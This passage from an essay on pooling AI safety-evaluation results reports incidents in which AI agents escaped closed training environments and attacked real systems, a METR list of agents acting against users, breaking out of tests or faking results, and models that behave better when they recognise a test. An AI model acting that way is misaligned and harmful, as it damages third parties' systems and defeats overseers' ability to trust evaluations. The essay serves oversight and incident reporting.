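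In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, partly because the models had said in their reasoning that they were in a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief despite strong evidence against it, and that the models had acted recklessly. It now classified the same incidents as misalignment. Anthropic has given METR, an independent evaluator, access to its records and staff for a separate investigation.

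Six runs out of the 141,006 reviewed, or about 1 in 23,500, doesn't show how often a model attacks real systems when it can. That rate should count only runs in which the connection really was open, but the 141,006 were all the runs in which Anthropic thought Claude could have got online, presumably a much larger number. The search had also missed some runs, including the one behind the fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records of many kinds, using an automated filter that passed 9.2 million to Claude for review, and found no further cases as serious. Dividing the seven runs now known by 481 million would give a meaningless rate, because most of those records came from other kinds of work. The total of seven also excludes an incident that the UK institute reported from its own tests of Claude Mythos 5.

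An early exchange of warnings would probably have helped with these incidents, whereas pooling counts could not have revealed them before anyone had noticed them. If OpenAI had told other developers in late May that its agents were reaching the internet from closed training environments, they could have started checking their own systems about eight weeks sooner. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) describes the formal systems that aviation and healthcare have for exchanging warnings, which collect reports of near-misses as well as accidents so that investigators can study them individually and together.

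METR has compiled 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to track such cases systematically. The list resembles the side-effect reports doctors send to the FDA. It can show what kinds of harm occur, but without the number of runs, it can't show how often they occur or whose models are worse.

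### Five developers and 10,000 runs

An invented example shows how much pooling could add for behaviours that developers do test for. Five developers each test a model in 2,000 runs designed to reveal a dangerous behaviour, and none of them sees it.

If a model's true rate is p, the chance of seeing no cases in 2,000 independent runs is (1 − p)^2000. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.15%, so each developer can exclude higher rates with 95% confidence. Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives nearly the same limit. For the developers' combined 10,000 runs, that limit is 0.03%.

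That lower limit applies to every developer only if all five share one rate. Suppose four of the models never show the behaviour and the fifth shows it in 0.12% of runs. The fifth developer would expect 2.4 events in 2,000 runs, but it has a 9% chance (0.9988^2,000) of seeing none, in which case all five developers would report no events. The pooled limit of 0.03% would be correct for the average rate of 0.024%, but a regulator who applied it to each model would be wrong about the fifth, whose rate is four times the limit.

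The pool is much better at ruling out a danger that all the models share. If all five models showed the behaviour at a rate of 0.12%, the chance that no developer would see it would be about 1 in 160,000. A clean result from five developers is therefore good evidence against a shared flaw, such as one caused by a training method they all use, but weak evidence against a flaw in only one developer's model.

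If no developer sees an event, the data contain almost no information about whether the models' rates differ. A few events would help. If there were three and the models had equal rates, the chance of all three occurring at the same developer would be 1 in 25.

A hierarchical model is a compromise between separate limits and a single shared one, like the partial pooling that Hong and colleagues applied to their five laboratory tasks. In one standard version, assuming that the developers' rates resemble one another has the same effect as adding some data:

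estimated rate = (events + assumed events) ÷ (runs + assumed runs)

If analysts expect an average rate of 0.03%, with a spread between developers as large as the average itself, the calculation adds 1 event and 3,333 runs to each developer's results. After 2,000 runs, a developer with no events then has an estimated rate of 1 ÷ 5,333, or 0.019%, and one with three events has an estimated rate of 4 ÷ 5,333, or 0.075%, half its raw rate of 0.15%.

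| How analysts treat a developer with no events in 2,000 runs | Highest rate they can't exclude |
|---|---|
| Use only its own runs | 0.15% |
| Hierarchical model, assumed average of 0.1% | 0.10% |
| Hierarchical model, assumed average of 0.03% | 0.056% |
| Assume that all five developers share one rate | 0.03% |

The two middle rows differ only in their starting assumption. A full analysis would estimate the average and the spread from the data, but results from five developers with no events provide very little information about the spread, so the analyst's assumption would largely determine the answer. For a decision about one developer's model, that developer's own limit of 0.15% is the safest figure to use, with the pooled figures as additional information.

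All of this also assumes that runs are independent, and they often are not. Testers commonly repeat each scenario many times, and a scenario that provokes a model once may well do so again. Four of the seven runs in Anthropic's incidents were repeats of one evaluation, and all four attacked the same company. Statisticians adjust for this with a formula for the effective number of runs:

effective runs = runs ÷ (1 + (repeats per scenario − 1) × correlation between repeats)

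If the 2,000 runs consist of 100 scenarios repeated 20 times, even a correlation of 0.1 between runs of the same scenario reduces them to about 690 effective runs, and the limit rises from 0.15% to 0.43%. If all five developers used the same 100 scenarios, runs from different developers would be correlated too. Sharing scenarios makes results easier to compare but leaves more situations untested.

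### Comparing each new model with its predecessor

Developers' tests differ so much that an average rate across them may have no clear meaning. An analyst could avoid much of this problem by comparing each developer's new model only with its old one, on that developer's own tests, just as the drug pools compared patients only with others in the same trial.

In another invented example, five developers each run their own tests 2,000 times on an old model and 2,000 times on a new one:

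| Developer | Events, old model | Events, new model | Excess on new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 9 | 2.5 |
| B | 10 | 18 | 4.0 |
| C | 1 | 4 | 1.5 |
| D | 6 | 11 | 2.5 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 21 | 42 | 10.5 |

The excess is the number of events on the new model minus half of the developer's total, as in Peto's method. None of the five comparisons is statistically significant on its own, but pooled they give an odds ratio of 1.95 (1.19 to 3.21, p = 0.008), which is fairly strong evidence that new models show the behaviour more often than old ones. Developer B's tests provoke the behaviour far more often than developer C's, but this doesn't distort the result, because each developer runs the same tests on its old and new models. If developers ran different numbers of tests on their old and new models, adding up the columns could produce Simpson's paradox, so analysts should compare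 the models within each developer before pooling.

This design can't show how common the behaviour is, and it can still fail if a test is poor. For example, the easier format of the virology test showed no difference between o1 and o3. Both models would also need to be tested with the same instructions, tools and limits on effort.

Anthropic has published a comparison of roughly this kind. It built a simulated version of the test in which Claude Mythos 5 had attacked real systems. In the simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. If other developers ran similar comparisons, analysts could ask whether newer models are generally improving or whether Anthropic's are an exception.

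### Models that recognize tests, and other obstacles

The newer models in Anthropic's comparison took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about what the 30% means for real situations. Test results are less relevant to actual use if a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test, and more runs don't correct this. If the models of all five developers behave better under test, a pool of 10,000 runs gives a narrow interval around a rate that is too low. Comparing old and new models doesn't remove the problem either, because newer models may be better at recognizing tests.

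Developers could record whether a model mentioned being tested and report those runs separately. This would be worth doing, though such statements are an imperfect guide. Mythos 5 repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation, but it mostly kept attacking in reruns where Anthropic made it clearer that the targets were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Time is another obstacle. Stanford's 2026 AI Index warned that tests meant to stay hard for years were being "saturated in months", according to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026). If pooling were slow, developers would replace both the models and the tests before enough runs had been collected. Developers would need to test at about the same time, as with uplift trials, and send in their counts within weeks.

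Some results are missing because developers never ran the tests. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, compared eight developers in *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) and noted that Anthropic's evaluations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not cover chemical risks. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, crediting the company's wider set of evaluations and its work with outside testers. A table with a row for each developer and a column for each planned test would make gaps easy to see, especially if developers had to register tests before running them.

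Such a table could also discourage testing if readers looked only at the number of events, because a developer that looks harder will find more. Anthropic, for example, found a fourth incident because it was preparing for outside scrutiny. The comparison would be fairer if the table also included the number of runs and described how each developer searched.

Companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy, since results for an unreleased model can reveal what it can do and when it might come out. Rivals that exchange commercially sensitive information risk breaking competition law in both the EU and the US, and an agreement to delay their products would raise greater concern. Sharing counts of dangerous behaviour in released models seems unlikely to cause legal trouble by itself. Companies usually reduce the risk by each sending their data to an independent body, which publishes only what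 competitors may safely see.

METR has already tried a version of this arrangement. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents used inside the companies. METR told readers that it had redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where the report noted otherwise. Outsiders can learn from that statement whether the secrecy affected the conclusions, although they still can't repeat the analysis.

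Given these obstacles, a shared record of incidents and near-misses would probably be the most useful for the least effort. It doesn't require identical tests, and two or three reports would have been enough to reveal a common supplier. Pooling comparisons between old and new models would be the next most useful. A single average rate for the industry would be harder to interpret and easier to misuse than either.

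### Who could require the results

All the exercises described so far depended on developers' consent or on access to models already on sale. No AI regulator has files as complete as those the FDA used to check antidepressant makers' lists of trials.

The European Commission comes closest to being able to collect comparable evaluation results from several developers. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, document the tests and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand that documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine companies that refuse. It can also evaluate a model itself if the documents are not enough, or to investigate risks that affect the EU as a whole. It could therefore ask several developers for data on runs and events in the same format,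 if it could justify each request as part of checking compliance.

The Commission must protect trade secrets, so it could probably publish pooled findings but not every developer's records. The Act also exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. The scope of this exemption is debatable, but it might cover models that developers don't intend to release, such as the OpenAI model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face incident.

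California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and relies more on disclosure. Large developers must publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and report critical safety incidents to it, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek penalties from developers that don't comply. But the law gives the office no general power to demand the counts behind the summaries.

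Its definition of a critical incident is also narrow. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury, so most of the 2026 incidents would probably not qualify under that part. A separate part covers models that deceive their developer to escape its controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and clearly raises the risk of catastrophe. From 2027 the office must publish a yearly report with anonymous, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. The report will pool incidents but won't include the number of runs.

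The AI Kill Switch Act, a federal bill introduced in July 2026, would leave the same gap. It cites the Hugging Face breach as an example of the danger, but would require companies to report only incidents that occur outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. All four developers' incidents happened during tests, so the bill as introduced would not have required any of the four to report them.
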